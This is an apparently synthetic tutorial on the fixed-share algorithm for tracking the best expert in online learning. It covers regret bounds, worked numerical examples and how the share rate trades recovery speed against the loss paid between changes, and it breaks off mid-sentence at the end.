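# Fixed share and tracking change points in online learning: how weight sharing restores accuracy after a change, and what adaptivity costs

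## Learning from expert advice when the best expert changes

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the part of machine learning in which data arrive one item at a time and the learner must predict each answer before seeing it. The learner has several sources of predictions, called experts, and does not know which is reliable. It combines their predictions using weights, which it revises as the errors come in. For instance, a forecaster of household electricity use might combine a few moving averages with a linear model.

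The standard method works very well when the same source stays best throughout. If the data change and another source becomes best, it can take thousands of rounds to shift its weight to the new one. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) addressed this problem with an algorithm called fixed share, which redistributes a small fraction of the weight among all the sources in every round.

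### The protocol

An expert is any source of predictions whose loss the learner can score each round: a model, a rule, a threshold. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, use the word just as broadly, and the standard theory makes no assumption about what goes on inside an expert. There are N experts and T rounds, and T is the horizon. Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, spells out the order of events within a round, which matters for everything that follows:

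1. The learner commits to a weight for each expert. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.
2. The environment reveals a loss between 0 and 1 for every expert.
3. The learner incurs the weighted average of those losses.
4. The learner updates the weights for the next round.

The weighted average in step 3 is the expected loss of a learner that picks an expert at random, using the weights as probabilities. If the loss is convex, a learner that averages the experts' numerical forecasts using the same weights does at least as well. If the losses do not fit between 0 and 1, one can rescale and clip them, as Hu does for heavy-tailed forecasting errors, but the guarantees then apply only to the clipped losses.

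A learner cannot guarantee a small total loss, because all the experts may be bad. Researchers therefore usually measure its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of a benchmark. For static regret, the benchmark is the best single expert in hindsight.

### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm goes by several names, among them Hedge and multiplicative weights. Write w(t, i) for the weight of expert i in round t and ℓ(t, i) for its loss. Every expert starts with weight 1/N, and after each round the learner sets

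w(t+1, i) = w(t, i) · exp(−η · ℓ(t, i)) / Z(t),

where Z(t) is whatever number makes the new weights sum to one. The learning rate η controls how strongly one round's loss changes an expert's weight. At η = 0.5, an expert that loses 0.5 more than a rival in some round sees its weight relative to that rival shrink by a factor of e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. With η near zero the weights hardly leave their uniform start, and with a very large η the learner simply follows whichever expert has the lowest total so far.

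Multiplying the updates together shows that an expert's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total past loss). Warmuth (2006) uses this equivalent form as the definition in *Online Learning and Bregman Divergences*. The ratio between two experts' weights therefore depends only on the difference between their total losses, not on the order in which the losses arrived.

For any η > 0, the algorithm satisfies

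static regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The first term comes from starting with equal weights on all N candidates, and it falls as η rises. The second comes from reacting to each round's loss, and it rises with η. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a static regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). This result comes from Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's 2006 textbook. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for losses between 0 and L, which multiplies the second term by L².

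This bound holds for every sequence of losses, with no statistical assumption, and regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound depends on the number of experts only through a logarithm. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, note that nobody can improve the √T rate in general for bounded losses. The learner doesn't need to know T beforehand. According to *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010), a decreasing learning rate of η = √(4 ln N / t) in round t keeps the static regret below √(T ln N). This is √2 times the bound for a known T.

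### Regret against a sequence of experts

All of this compares the learner with a single expert, fixed for all rounds. Gopalan and Seethamraju (2015), in *Online Prediction & Learning*, give a small example of how weak that comparison can be. Over T rounds, the outcomes are 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. One expert always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and each wrong prediction adds 1 to the loss. Each expert's total loss is T/2, while a strategy that switches from the first expert to the second at the halfway point has zero loss.

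Tracking regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best sequence of experts with at most S switches. The sequence assigns one expert to each round, and a switch occurs when the expert differs from the one in the previous round. Tracking regret is also called switching or shifting regret, and Hu calls it dynamic regret. With S = 0, it is static regret. A larger S allows more sequences, so tracking regret never decreases as S increases. When S = T − 1, where T is the number of rounds, the sequence can use the best expert in every round, and Gopalan and Seethamraju point out that no algorithm can then keep its regret growing more slowly than T. Tracking is a sensible aim only when S is small compared with T.

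For small S, the aim is attainable in principle by treating every permitted sequence as an expert and running exponential weights over the sequences. With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and at most one switch, there are 899,920 sequences, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number and comes to about 262. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of switches, as Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) observe in *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts*.

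### Changes in the data and changes of the best expert

A change point is a round at which the distribution that generates the data changes. S counts switches in the comparison sequence, and many change points require no switch. Suppose the data become harder and every expert's loss rises by 0.1. Exponential weights depend only on differences between losses, so the rise doesn't affect them. If a poor expert improves but still trails the leader, the learner should keep its weight where it is. It has to move weight only when a different expert becomes the best.

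Researchers have worked out this distinction most fully for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, call the number of distribution changes a quite pessimistic measure of difficulty and prove a bound that grows instead with the number of times the best option changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, argue that even this count is too high. If a new option takes the lead by a margin δ and the old one regains it within roughly 1/δ² rounds, a learner loses little by ignoring both changes. Their algorithm therefore aims to restart only after shifts that leave no option safe to keep playing.

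The best expert can also change when the data do not. Some experts learn as they go, so one that starts badly may later overtake the leader. The learner has to move its weight in that case too.

### A running example

Take N = 10 experts, T = 10,000 rounds and η = 0.5. In every round the best expert loses 0.25 and each of the others loses 0.75. Expert A is best for the first 5,000 rounds. Then the data change, and expert B is best for the remaining 5,000.

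In the first half, A gains 0.5 on each rival per round. It holds more than half of the total weight after nine rounds and over 99 per cent after 28. The learner's total loss over this half is only about 4.8 higher than A's.

By round 5,000, however, A's total loss is 1,250 and B's is 3,750, so B's weight is e^(−1250) times A's. From then on, B gains 0.5 per round on A, the same rate at which it fell behind.

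| After round | A's total loss | B's total loss | B's weight relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 3,750 | about 10^(−543) |
| 7,500 | 3,125 | 4,375 | about 10^(−271) |
| 9,900 | 4,925 | 4,975 | about 10^(−11) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

B catches up with A only at the end of the last round. The recovery time, the number of rounds after a change until the new best expert outweighs the old one, is therefore about 5,000 rounds, as long as the whole period before the change. For nearly all of that time, the learner follows A and loses 0.75 per round, while B loses 0.25.

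A different learning rate would not help, because the new best expert overtakes the old one when their total losses cross, whatever the value of η. The recovery time is the old expert's lead divided by the new expert's gain per round. If B had lost 0.65 a round after the change and A 0.75, B would have needed 25,000 rounds to catch up. With η at about 0.043, the value that minimises the static bound here, the crossing still falls at round 10,000. The weight just shifts more gradually, with B reaching a tenth of it about 100 rounds before then instead of nine.

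Hu describes the learner in this position as over-committed to a regime that has ended, and attributes the problem to the multiplicative update itself, not to a loose analysis. Exponential weights were introduced as a more lenient alternative to the Halving Algorithm, an older method that eliminates an expert after a single mistake. Warmuth's tutorial presents weights as the way to avoid wiping experts out, but a weight of 10^(−543) has the same effect as zero for thousands of rounds.

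Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, observed the failure in a simulation with 20,000 experts and 1,400 rounds, divided into seven segments of 200. The good expert in each segment had an expected square loss of 0.0075 per round, against 0.083 for the others, and the good experts came in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Exponential weights concentrated the weight on expert 1 in the first segment and failed to move it when the good expert changed. After that, the learner's loss grew at the best possible rate whenever expert 1 was good again and at a typical expert's rate otherwise. With fixed share, the learner recovered after every shift.

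The learner in this simulation got stuck even though its static guarantee was far stronger than a √T bound. For square loss, with the prediction rule that Bousquet and Warmuth used, static regret cannot exceed half the logarithm of the number of experts (just under 5 here), however long the sequence.

### Why low static regret does not rule this out

In the running example, the learner's total loss is about 5,003.6. Experts A and B tie as the best single expert in hindsight, each with a loss of 5,000, so the learner's static regret is about 3.6. This is far below the bound of 630 for η = 0.5 and also below the bound of 107 for the best choice of η. By this measure the learner has done almost perfectly. But the best sequence with one switch loses only 2,500, so the learner's tracking regret for S = 1 is about 2,504.

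In the first half, the learner loses about 2,495 less than B because it follows A. In the second half, it loses about 2,499 more than B. Static regret adds these two differences, which nearly cancel, so a small total does not show that the learner did well after the change. Adaptive regret measures regret separately over every interval of a given length, so early success cannot offset later failure in this way.

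Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz remark that the static bound is meaningful if one of the experts makes few mistakes. Here the best single expert loses an average of 0.5 per round over the full horizon, twice as much as whichever of A and B is better at the time. A learner can match that expert's loss while following the wrong expert half the time.

### Two demands that conflict

A learner that must adapt to changes has to discount old evidence, so that no expert builds up a lead that takes thousands of rounds to cancel. While nothing changes, though, the old evidence is still correct, and a learner that discounts it adds to its loss in every round by returning weight to experts it has already found to be worse. Hu similarly notes that restarting weights too aggressively in stable periods spreads the weight out and makes the learner slower to concentrate it on the best expert.

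The crudest form of forgetting is to reset all the weights at regular intervals. If the learner in the running example resets its weights to 1/10 every 100 rounds, it incurs a regret of about 4.8 in each block while it finds the best expert again, or about 483 over 100 blocks. With the change at round 5,000, the regret without resets is 2,504. Even a change in the middle of a block would add only about 25 to the 483. If the best expert never changes, however, plain exponential weights has a regret of only 4.8, while the learner that resets still has 483. More frequent resets shorten the recovery further, but the learner then spends most of its time relearning what it knew. Resetting every ten rounds gives a regret of about 3,616, which is more than never resetting, even with the change.

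## The fixed-share update and the proof of its guarantee

Fixed share corrects the weights in every round, but by much less than a full reset. After the usual update, the learner takes a fraction α of the total weight, called the share rate, and divides it equally among the N experts.

Herbster and Warmuth presented the algorithm at a machine learning conference in 1995 and published the journal version in 1998. It is a small change to Vladimir Vovk's older algorithm for following a single best expert, and it needs just as little computation. It stores one weight per expert and updates each weight in constant time per round.

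### The two steps

The loss update is the same as in exponential weights:

v(t, i) = w(t, i) · exp(−η · ℓ(t, i)) / Z(t),

where Z(t) is again the number that makes the results sum to one. The share step then sets the weights for the next round:

w(t+1, i) = (1 − α) · v(t, i) + α/N.

The new weights still sum to one, because the learner removes a total weight of α and adds α/N to each of the N experts. The share step changes an expert's weight by α(1/N − v(t, i)), so experts with weight above 1/N lose weight and those below 1/N gain it. With α = 0 the algorithm is plain exponential weights. With α = 1 the weights are uniform in every round, and the learner ignores all past losses.

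Since v(t, i) cannot be negative, every weight is at least α/N after the share step. In the running example, B's weight had fallen to about 10^(−543) times A's by the time B became the best expert. Under fixed share with 10 experts and α = 0.001, B's weight could not have fallen below 0.0001. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) still applies the same two steps, with the same floor, to experts whose losses include the cost of portfolio turnover.

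### One round by hand

In an example with three experts, η = 0.5 and α = 0.03, the floor α/N is 0.01. Expert 1 has been best for some time and holds most of the weight, but expert 3 does best in this round.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start of the round | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Loss | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| exp(−η · loss) | 0.741 | 0.905 | 1 |
| Weight times this factor | 0.667 | 0.081 | 0.010 |
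| After the loss update | 0.879 | 0.107 | 0.013 |
| After the share step | 0.863 | 0.114 | 0.023 |

The learner's loss is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.558. The products in the fourth row sum to Z(t) = 0.758, and dividing each product by Z(t) gives the fifth row. For the last row, the learner multiplies each weight by 0.97 and adds 0.01.

The loss update raises expert 3's weight by about a third, and the share step then adds another 0.0096. Expert 1 loses 0.016 in the share step but is still well ahead. The order of the experts stays the same because the share step applies the same rule to every weight. The 0.01 matters most for expert 3, because it would have ended the round with that much weight even if it had started with 10^(−100).

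### The original form of the update

Herbster and Warmuth's own rule differs slightly from this one, as a footnote in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) points out. Each expert shares weight only with the other experts and gets none of its own contribution back. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) still states the algorithm in this way. With β for the rate in the original form, the share step is

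w(t+1, i) = (1 − β) · v(t, i) + β/(N − 1) · (the sum of v(t, j) over all j other than i).

The weights v sum to one, so the sum in brackets is 1 − v(t, i). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

w(t+1, i) = (1 − βN/(N − 1)) · v(t, i) + β/(N − 1).

The original rule is the two-step update with α = βN/(N − 1). With 10 experts, β = 0.009 corresponds to α = 0.01. With two experts, α is twice β, so anyone who copies a rate from a paper needs to check which form the paper uses. The conversion fails only if β is above (N − 1)/N, because α would then exceed 1. For example, with two experts and β = 1, the original rule swaps the two weights every round. Rates this high are unsuitable when changes are rare.

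### A mixture over expert sequences

Fixed share can also be derived from exponential weights run over all N^T sequences of experts, which is impractical to do directly. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) prove that fixed share is exactly equivalent to this method, provided the sequences start with suitable unequal weights.

Those starting weights form a prior, a probability distribution over sequences of experts that the learner fixes before it sees any losses. A sequence drawn from this prior starts with an expert chosen uniformly at random. Before each later round, it keeps the current expert with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it draws an expert uniformly at random from all N, possibly the same one. The sequence therefore stays with its current expert with probability 1 − α + α/N and moves to each other expert with probability α/N. The total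 probability of switching to a different expert is α(N − 1)/N, which is the rate β in Herbster and Warmuth's form.

This process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next expert depends only on the current one. A sequence with S switches has prior probability

(1/N) · (α/N)^S · (1 − α + α/N)^(T − 1 − S).

With three experts, three rounds and α = 0.03, there are 27 possible sequences of experts. Each of the three that never switch has probability 0.320, and together they hold 96 per cent of the prior. The 12 sequences with one switch have probability 0.0033 each, and the 12 with two switches have probability 0.00003 each. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) defines the complexity of a sequence as the negative logarithm of this prior probability. Persistent sequences therefore have low complexity when the share rate is small, and frequently switching sequences have low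 complexity when it is large.

Fixed share with α = 0.01 resembles resetting the weights every 100 rounds, in that a sequence from the prior makes a fresh draw once every 100 rounds on average. But the draws can fall in any round, and fixed share averages over all their possible timings, giving more weight to those that would have led to lower losses.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of losses, as the static bound does. It therefore does not depend on the natural interpretation of the prior as a belief that nature picks an expert, lets it generate the data for a while and then picks another. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, call this interpretation tenuous because experts normally only predict the data rather than generate them.

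### Why N weights are enough

The mixture learner weights each sequence by its prior probability times exp(−η × its total loss so far). The learner's weight on expert i in the next round is the combined weight of all the sequences that use i in that round, divided by the total weight of all sequences. The running example has 10^10,000 sequences, but fixed share computes the same weights from 10 numbers.

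This works because the weights of all sequences that use expert j in round t change in the same way, even if their histories differ. The loss in round t multiplies each weight by exp(−η · ℓ(t, j)). The prior then moves the same fraction of each weight to any given expert in round t + 1, since that fraction depends only on j. So the learner only needs to keep the combined weight of these sequences.

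Write V(t, j) for this combined weight after the loss in round t. The combined weight of the sequences that use expert i in round t + 1 is

(1 − α) · V(t, i) + (α/N) · (V(t, 1) + … + V(t, N)).

The (1 − α) part comes from sequences that kept expert i, and the rest comes from sequences that drew i afresh. Dividing by the total gives the share step. Both methods start with weight 1/N on each expert and then apply the same rule, so by induction their weights agree in every round.

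As a check, suppose the three experts start with equal weights and have the losses in the table above in round 1. There are nine possible sequences of experts for rounds 1 and 2, and three of them end with expert 3. Those three have a combined weight of (0.01 × 0.741 + 0.01 × 0.905 + 0.98 × 1)/3 = 0.332, which is 0.377 of the total weight of 0.882. Fixed share computes the same fraction in two steps. The loss update gives expert 3 a weight of 0.378, and the share update changes it to 0.97 × 0.378 + 0.01 = 0.377.

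This calculation does not use the horizon T. A sequence's path after the next round does not affect the current weights, because the probabilities of all its possible continuations sum to one. The learner needs T only if α and η are set using it.

Koolen and de Rooij describe the same calculation using a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from one step to the next and each observation depends on the current state. Here the state is the expert in use, and the forward algorithm, the standard method for tracking the probability of each state, becomes fixed share. In general, the forward algorithm has to consider every pair of old and new states, which would take about N² operations per round, or a million with 1,000 experts. Fixed share needs only a number proportional to N, because every expert contributes weight to a common pool and the learner divides the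 pool in the same way regardless of where the weight came from. Koolen and de Rooij therefore allow a draw to return the current expert, so that an expert receives part of its own contribution back. Otherwise the division would depend on the source of the weight, and their model would no longer have a single pool.

Researchers did not realize at first that a plain mixture was enough to track the best expert. Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, recalls a feeling that the Aggregating Algorithm, a general method that includes Bayesian averaging as a special case, was not sufficient for this. Koolen and de Rooij credit Vovk with describing fixed share as an instance of that algorithm. The mixture also extends easily to a set of experts that grows over time. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) proves the equivalence for this case, where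 the learner divides the shared weight among the experts that exist in the current round.

### The tracking bound

For losses between 0 and 1, any α strictly between 0 and 1 and any comparison sequence with S switches, fixed share satisfies

tracking regret ≤ ln N / η + S · ln(N/α) / η + (T − 1 − S) · ln(1/(1 − α)) / η + ηT/8.

The proof below follows *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012). It uses one inequality about a single round, a rearranged sum, and two facts about the share step. Let e(t) be the expert that the comparison sequence uses in round t.

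**One round.** Write L(t) for the learner's loss in round t, the weighted average of the experts' losses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random quantities confined to an interval, implies that

L(t) ≤ −ln Z(t) / η + η/8,

where Z(t) is the weighted average of exp(−η · ℓ(t, j)) over the experts j. The loss update defines v(t, i) as w(t, i) · exp(−η · ℓ(t, i)) / Z(t). Taking logarithms and solving for Z(t) gives −ln Z(t) = η · ℓ(t, i) + ln(v(t, i)/w(t, i)). Substituting this into the inequality yields, for every expert i,

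L(t) − ℓ(t, i) ≤ ln(v(t, i)/w(t, i)) / η + η/8.

In words, the learner can do much worse than expert i in a round only if the loss update raises i's weight by a large factor. That cannot continue for long, because no weight can exceed one. In the worked round, the learner lost 0.558 more than expert 3, whose weight rose by a factor of 1.319, and the right-hand side is ln(1.319)/0.5 + 0.0625, or about 0.616. Summing η/8 over all T rounds gives the term ηT/8.

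**The telescoping sum.** Apply the inequality in each round to the expert e(t) and add up the logarithms. Each round contributes ln v(t, e(t)) − ln w(t, e(t)). Now pair the v from each round with the w from the round after it. The sum becomes

ln(1/w(1, e(1))) + [the sum over t = 2, …, T of ln(v(t−1, e(t−1)) / w(t, e(t)))] + ln v(T, e(T)).

The starting weight is 1/N, so the first term equals ln N. The last term is the logarithm of a number no greater than one, so it is at most zero and we can drop it. That leaves ln N and the logarithms of the ratios in the middle. In exponential weights with a single expert as the benchmark, the weight does not change between rounds, so every ratio is one and every logarithm is zero. This gives the static bound, ln N / η + ηT/8.

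In a round without a switch, e(t) = e(t−1), and the share step has kept at least a fraction 1 − α of that expert's weight. The ratio is therefore at most 1/(1 − α), and the round adds at most ln(1/(1 − α)), which is about α when α is small. There are T − 1 − S such rounds after the first.

At a switch, where e(t) differs from e(t−1), the old expert's weight was at most one and the new expert's weight is at least the floor, α/N. The ratio of the old weight to the new is at most N/α, so the switch adds at most ln(N/α). The proof uses the floor only here. With exponential weights, the new expert's weight could be 10^(−543), and this term would be about 1,250.

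Adding these up and dividing the logarithms by η gives the bound. The table shows the size of each term in the running example, where N = 10, T = 10,000, S = 1 and η = 0.5, for a share rate of 0.001.

| What produces the term | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting weights | ln N / η | 4.6 |
| Switches | S · ln(N/α) / η | 18.4 |
| Later rounds without a switch | (T − 1 − S) · ln(1/(1 − α)) / η | 20.0 |
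| Hoeffding's inequality in every round | ηT/8 | 625 |

The bound is about 668, while exponential weights had a tracking regret of about 2,504 in the same example. Sharing accounts for less than 40 of the 668. The 625 was already in the static bound, and it is a worst-case figure. In the round worked by hand, the learner's loss exceeded −ln Z(t)/η by only 0.004, while the bound allows 0.0625. Once one expert holds nearly all the weight, this excess is close to zero, so the regret in an example like this is well below the bound. A smaller η would shrink the 625 and raise the other three terms.

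### What else the proof gives

The argument does not have to start in round 1. Suppose the benchmark is a single expert over an interval of τ rounds somewhere in the middle. The expert enters the interval with a weight of at least α/N, so ln(N/α) replaces ln N, and the regret over the interval is at most

[ln(N/α) + (τ − 1) · ln(1/(1 − α))] / η + ητ/8.

This is therefore a bound on adaptive regret. In the second half of the running example, it limits the learner's regret against B to about 341, whereas exponential weights lost 2,499 more than B over those rounds.

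Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a more general theorem, in which the benchmark can be a changing mixture of experts. They measure how much weight shifts between experts from one round to the next. Going from 80 and 20 per cent on two experts to 30 and 70 per cent shifts half the weight, so it adds half as much to the bound as a full switch. This matters if the best combination drifts gradually, since a count of switches would treat each small adjustment as a complete change of expert.

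### The same bound from the mixture

The mixture over sequences gives a shorter proof. Multiply Z(1), Z(2) and so on up to Z(T). The product equals the total weight of all the sequences at the end, that is, the sum of each one's prior probability times exp(−η × its total loss). By Hoeffding's inequality, the learner's total loss is at most −1/η times the logarithm of this sum, plus ηT/8. Every term in the sum is positive, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the comparison sequence alone. Keeping only that term gives

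tracking regret ≤ ln(1/prior probability of the comparison sequence) / η + ηT/8.

The logarithm splits into ln N for the initial choice, ln(N/α) for each switch and ln(1/(1 − α + α/N)) for each later round without a switch. These terms match those from the telescoping sum, except that the term for a round without a switch is slightly smaller, because the prior includes draws that return the same expert. In the running example, this reduces the 20.0 to 18.0.

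In this version, the bound on the extra loss from tracking depends only on the comparison sequence's prior probability. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, use the argument for log loss and observe that it suits cases in which only a few sequences contribute much to the sum. If many sequences do well, dropping all but one discards much of the sum, and the learner's regret can be far below the bound. They also compare the result with Herbster and Warmuth's original form, which at the same numerical rate has ln(N − 1) in place of ln N for each switch. This lowers the bound by about 0.11 per switch with 10 experts and 0.41 with three.

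### Log loss and other exp-concave losses

The term ηT/8 comes entirely from Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof needs because the learner's loss is an average of the experts' losses. For some loss functions, a learner that averages the experts' predictions can do without it. A loss is η-exp-concave if exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the prediction. For such a loss, concavity alone implies that the loss of the averaged prediction is at most −ln Z(t)/η. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged, and as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note, the η/8 is no longer needed. The bound becomes

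tracking regret ≤ [ln N + S · ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − S) · ln(1/(1 − α))] / η.

Log loss is the simplest case. Each expert gives a probability for every possible outcome, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Then exp(−loss) is that probability, so the condition holds with η = 1, and the loss of the averaged prediction equals −ln Z(t). At this learning rate, the loss update is Bayes' rule. The losses also need not lie between 0 and 1.

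With N, T, S and α as in the running example, the bound for log loss is 2.3 + 9.2 + 10.0, or about 21.5 over all 10,000 rounds. Log loss also measures the length of a compressed file, because a good code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. A compressor that combines 10 others by fixed share therefore produces a file at most about 31 bits longer than one that uses the best compressor before the change, the best one after it, and switches between them at exactly the right place.

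Squared error between 0 and 1 is exp-concave for η up to 1/2, so its bound is at most twice the one for log loss. A more elaborate way of combining the predictions allows η = 2, which gives the figure of half the logarithm of N for static regret in Bousquet and Warmuth's simulation. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to losses whose degree of exp-concavity falls over time. It uses a share rate that also falls and obtains a guarantee against every expert on every interval.

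A learner that picks one expert at random in each round does not get this benefit, even with squared error. Its expected loss is the average of the experts' losses, so the bound must again include the allowance of η/8 per round.

### Projecting the weights onto a floor

The term for a switch depends only on the floor, so a learner could also impose the floor directly. Herbster and Warmuth (2001) introduced an update of this kind in *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*. After the loss update, the learner replaces its weights with the closest set of weights that are all at least α/N. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, so the learner chooses the permitted weights x that minimise the sum of x(i) · ln(x(i)/v(t, i)).

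Projection raises any weight below the floor to the floor and scales the others down by a common factor so that the weights still sum to 1. With a floor of 0.01, weights of 0.950, 0.046 and 0.004 become 0.944, 0.046 and 0.010. In the round worked by hand, all three weights were above 0.01 after the loss update, so projection would have left them unchanged, while fixed share reduced the leader's weight by 0.016.

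Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the projection update satisfies

tracking regret ≤ ln N / η + S · ln(N/α) / η + ηT/8 + αT.

The bound differs from the fixed-share bound only in its term for rounds without a switch. Projecting the weights cannot increase the relative entropy between them and any benchmark that satisfies the floor, so those rounds add nothing to the telescoping sum. But a benchmark that puts all its weight on one expert does not satisfy the floor, so the proof compares the learner with a slightly blended version of that benchmark. The blended version can lose up to α more per round, which adds αT to the bound.

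Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe the two bounds as almost equivalent, with fixed share slightly better. At equal settings, however, the projection bound can be smaller. When α is small and switches are rare, the fixed-share term is close to αT/η, which is larger than the projection bound's αT if η is below 1. In the running example, the projection bound is about 658 and the fixed-share bound about 668. Hoeffding's inequality contributes 625 to each.

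## How the share rate sets the speed of recovery

A higher share rate α speeds up recovery after a change, but it also keeps more weight on the wrong experts while nothing changes. The recovery time depends on the logarithm of α, whereas the extra loss between changes is nearly proportional to α.

### The recovery time

Suppose one expert has led for a long time and another now becomes best, losing Δ less per round than the old leader. Each loss update multiplies the new expert's weight, relative to the old leader's, by e^(ηΔ). The share step raises the ratio further as long as the new expert is behind, because it adds the same amount to both weights. The ratio starts at α/N or more, because the new expert's weight is at least α/N and the old leader's is at most one. After n rounds it is therefore at least (α/N) · e^(ηΔn), unless the new expert has already overtaken. Setting this equal to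 one gives

recovery time ≤ ln(N/α) / (ηΔ),

rounded up to a whole round.

In the running example, η = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5, so B gains on A by a factor of e^0.25, or 1.284, per round. The formula gives a limit of about 37 rounds for α = 0.001 and about 18 for α = 0.1. Increasing the share rate a hundredfold only halves the limit, because each tenfold increase removes 9.2 rounds. The limit also grows logarithmically with the number of experts, so going from 10 experts to 1,000 would add about 18 rounds. It does not depend on how long A was the better expert, which determined how long B took to recover without sharing.

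Iterating the update round by round shows that B overtakes A after 29 rounds for α = 0.001 and after 9 for α = 0.1. The formula overestimates these times for two reasons. First, B starts above the floor because it still holds part of the weight it received in earlier rounds, about 4.5 times α/N in total. Second, B keeps receiving shares during the recovery, and the early ones have time to grow. When α is small, together these effects are like starting at about eight times the floor, which saves about eight rounds whatever the rate. At α = 0.1, A also starts with only 62 per cent of the weight, so B has less to overtake.

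B's weight is too small to matter for most of the recovery period. For α = 0.001, B has 0.05 per cent of the weight at the change, 0.9 per cent after ten rounds, 10 per cent after 20, 52 per cent after 29 and 94 per cent after 40.

We can check the formula on noisy losses with Bousquet and Warmuth's simulation, in which fixed share recovered after every shift. For their 20,000 experts, with η = 2, a gap of about 0.076 and a share rate of 6/1,399, the formula gives a recovery time of about 101 rounds, roughly half the length of a segment.

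In another of their simulations, two experts alternated, the first predicting well for 200 rounds at a time and the second for only 50. The formula gives a recovery time of about 97 rounds, or about 80 after allowing for the shares the expert receives before and during its recovery. Both figures exceed 50 rounds, so the second expert's weight never rose high enough during its short segments. Fixed share did worse than exponential weights, which in effect treated those segments as noise.

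### The cost in quiet periods

While the best expert stays the same, the weights settle at a level where the two steps cancel. Write q for the total weight on all the other experts, and suppose each of them loses Δ more per round than the best one. If q is small, the loss update shrinks it by a factor of about e^(−ηΔ), and the share step adds about α(N − 1)/N. The level at which these balance is

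q ≈ α · (N − 1)/N / (1 − e^(−ηΔ)).

In the running example, q is about 4.07α, or 0.41 per cent for α = 0.001. Iterating the update gives the same figure. For α = 0.1, the approximation gives 41 per cent and the iteration 38 per cent, because q is no longer small. The learner loses Δ · q more per round than the best expert throughout the quiet period.

With a smaller gap, the loss update removes less weight from the other experts, but that weight also adds less loss. The two effects nearly cancel when ηΔ is small, leaving an excess loss of about α(N − 1)/(Nη) per round. Even a very large gap does not eliminate the excess loss, because the share step returns α(N − 1)/N of the weight to the other experts before the next round, however badly they do.

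*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) shows that neither part of fixed share's regret comes from a loose proof. The analysis uses mix loss, a generalisation of log loss, and the original form of the update, whose rate is β = α(N − 1)/N. On an interval that starts after round 1, fixed share's worst-case regret is exactly ln((N − 1)/β), plus ln(1/(1 − β)) for every round after the interval's first. In the worst case, the good expert has an infinite loss just before the interval, and all the others have infinite losses during it. The learner finds the good expert after one round but still puts a weight of β on useless experts in every later round.

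Adamskiy and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some version of fixed share matches or beats its worst-case adaptive regret, if the share rate may vary over time. No other update can therefore lower both kinds of regret at once in the worst case.

### Four share rates in the running example

The table shows both costs for four share rates, along with the tracking regret over all 10,000 rounds.

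| Share rate α | Recovery limit from the formula | Rounds until B outweighs A | Weight off the best expert | Excess loss per quiet round | Tracking regret, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.4 | 9 | 38% | 0.192 | 1,931 |
| 0.01 | 27.6 | 20 | 4.1% | 0.0203 | 217 |
| 0.001 | 36.8 | 29 | 0.41% | 0.00203 | 39.6 |
| 0.0001 | 46.1 | 38 | 0.041% | 0.000203 | 26.0 |

Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.1 lets B overtake 29 rounds earlier, which reduces the loss by about 15. The higher rate then adds 0.19 to the loss in every quiet round, which cancels that reduction in about 80 rounds. In the running example, each quiet period lasts about 5,000 rounds.

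At the highest share rate, α = 0.1, B also leads with a smaller part of the total weight. It holds only 25 per cent when it passes A after nine rounds, and it never gets above 62 per cent.

All four share rates do better than exponential weights, whose tracking regret was about 2,504. But if the best expert never changed, α = 0.1 and α = 0.01 would lose about 1,900 and 200 more than that expert over 10,000 rounds, compared with 4.8 more for exponential weights.

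### The rate that minimises the bound

During a recovery, the learner loses up to Δ more per round than the new best expert, for at most about ln(N/α)/(ηΔ) rounds. The total excess loss is therefore at most about ln(N/α)/η, which is the tracking bound's term for a switch. The gap Δ cancels because a smaller gap makes the recovery longer but reduces the excess loss in each round. The excess loss of roughly α/η per quiet round likewise matches the bound's term for a round without a switch.

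The part of the bound that depends on α is therefore

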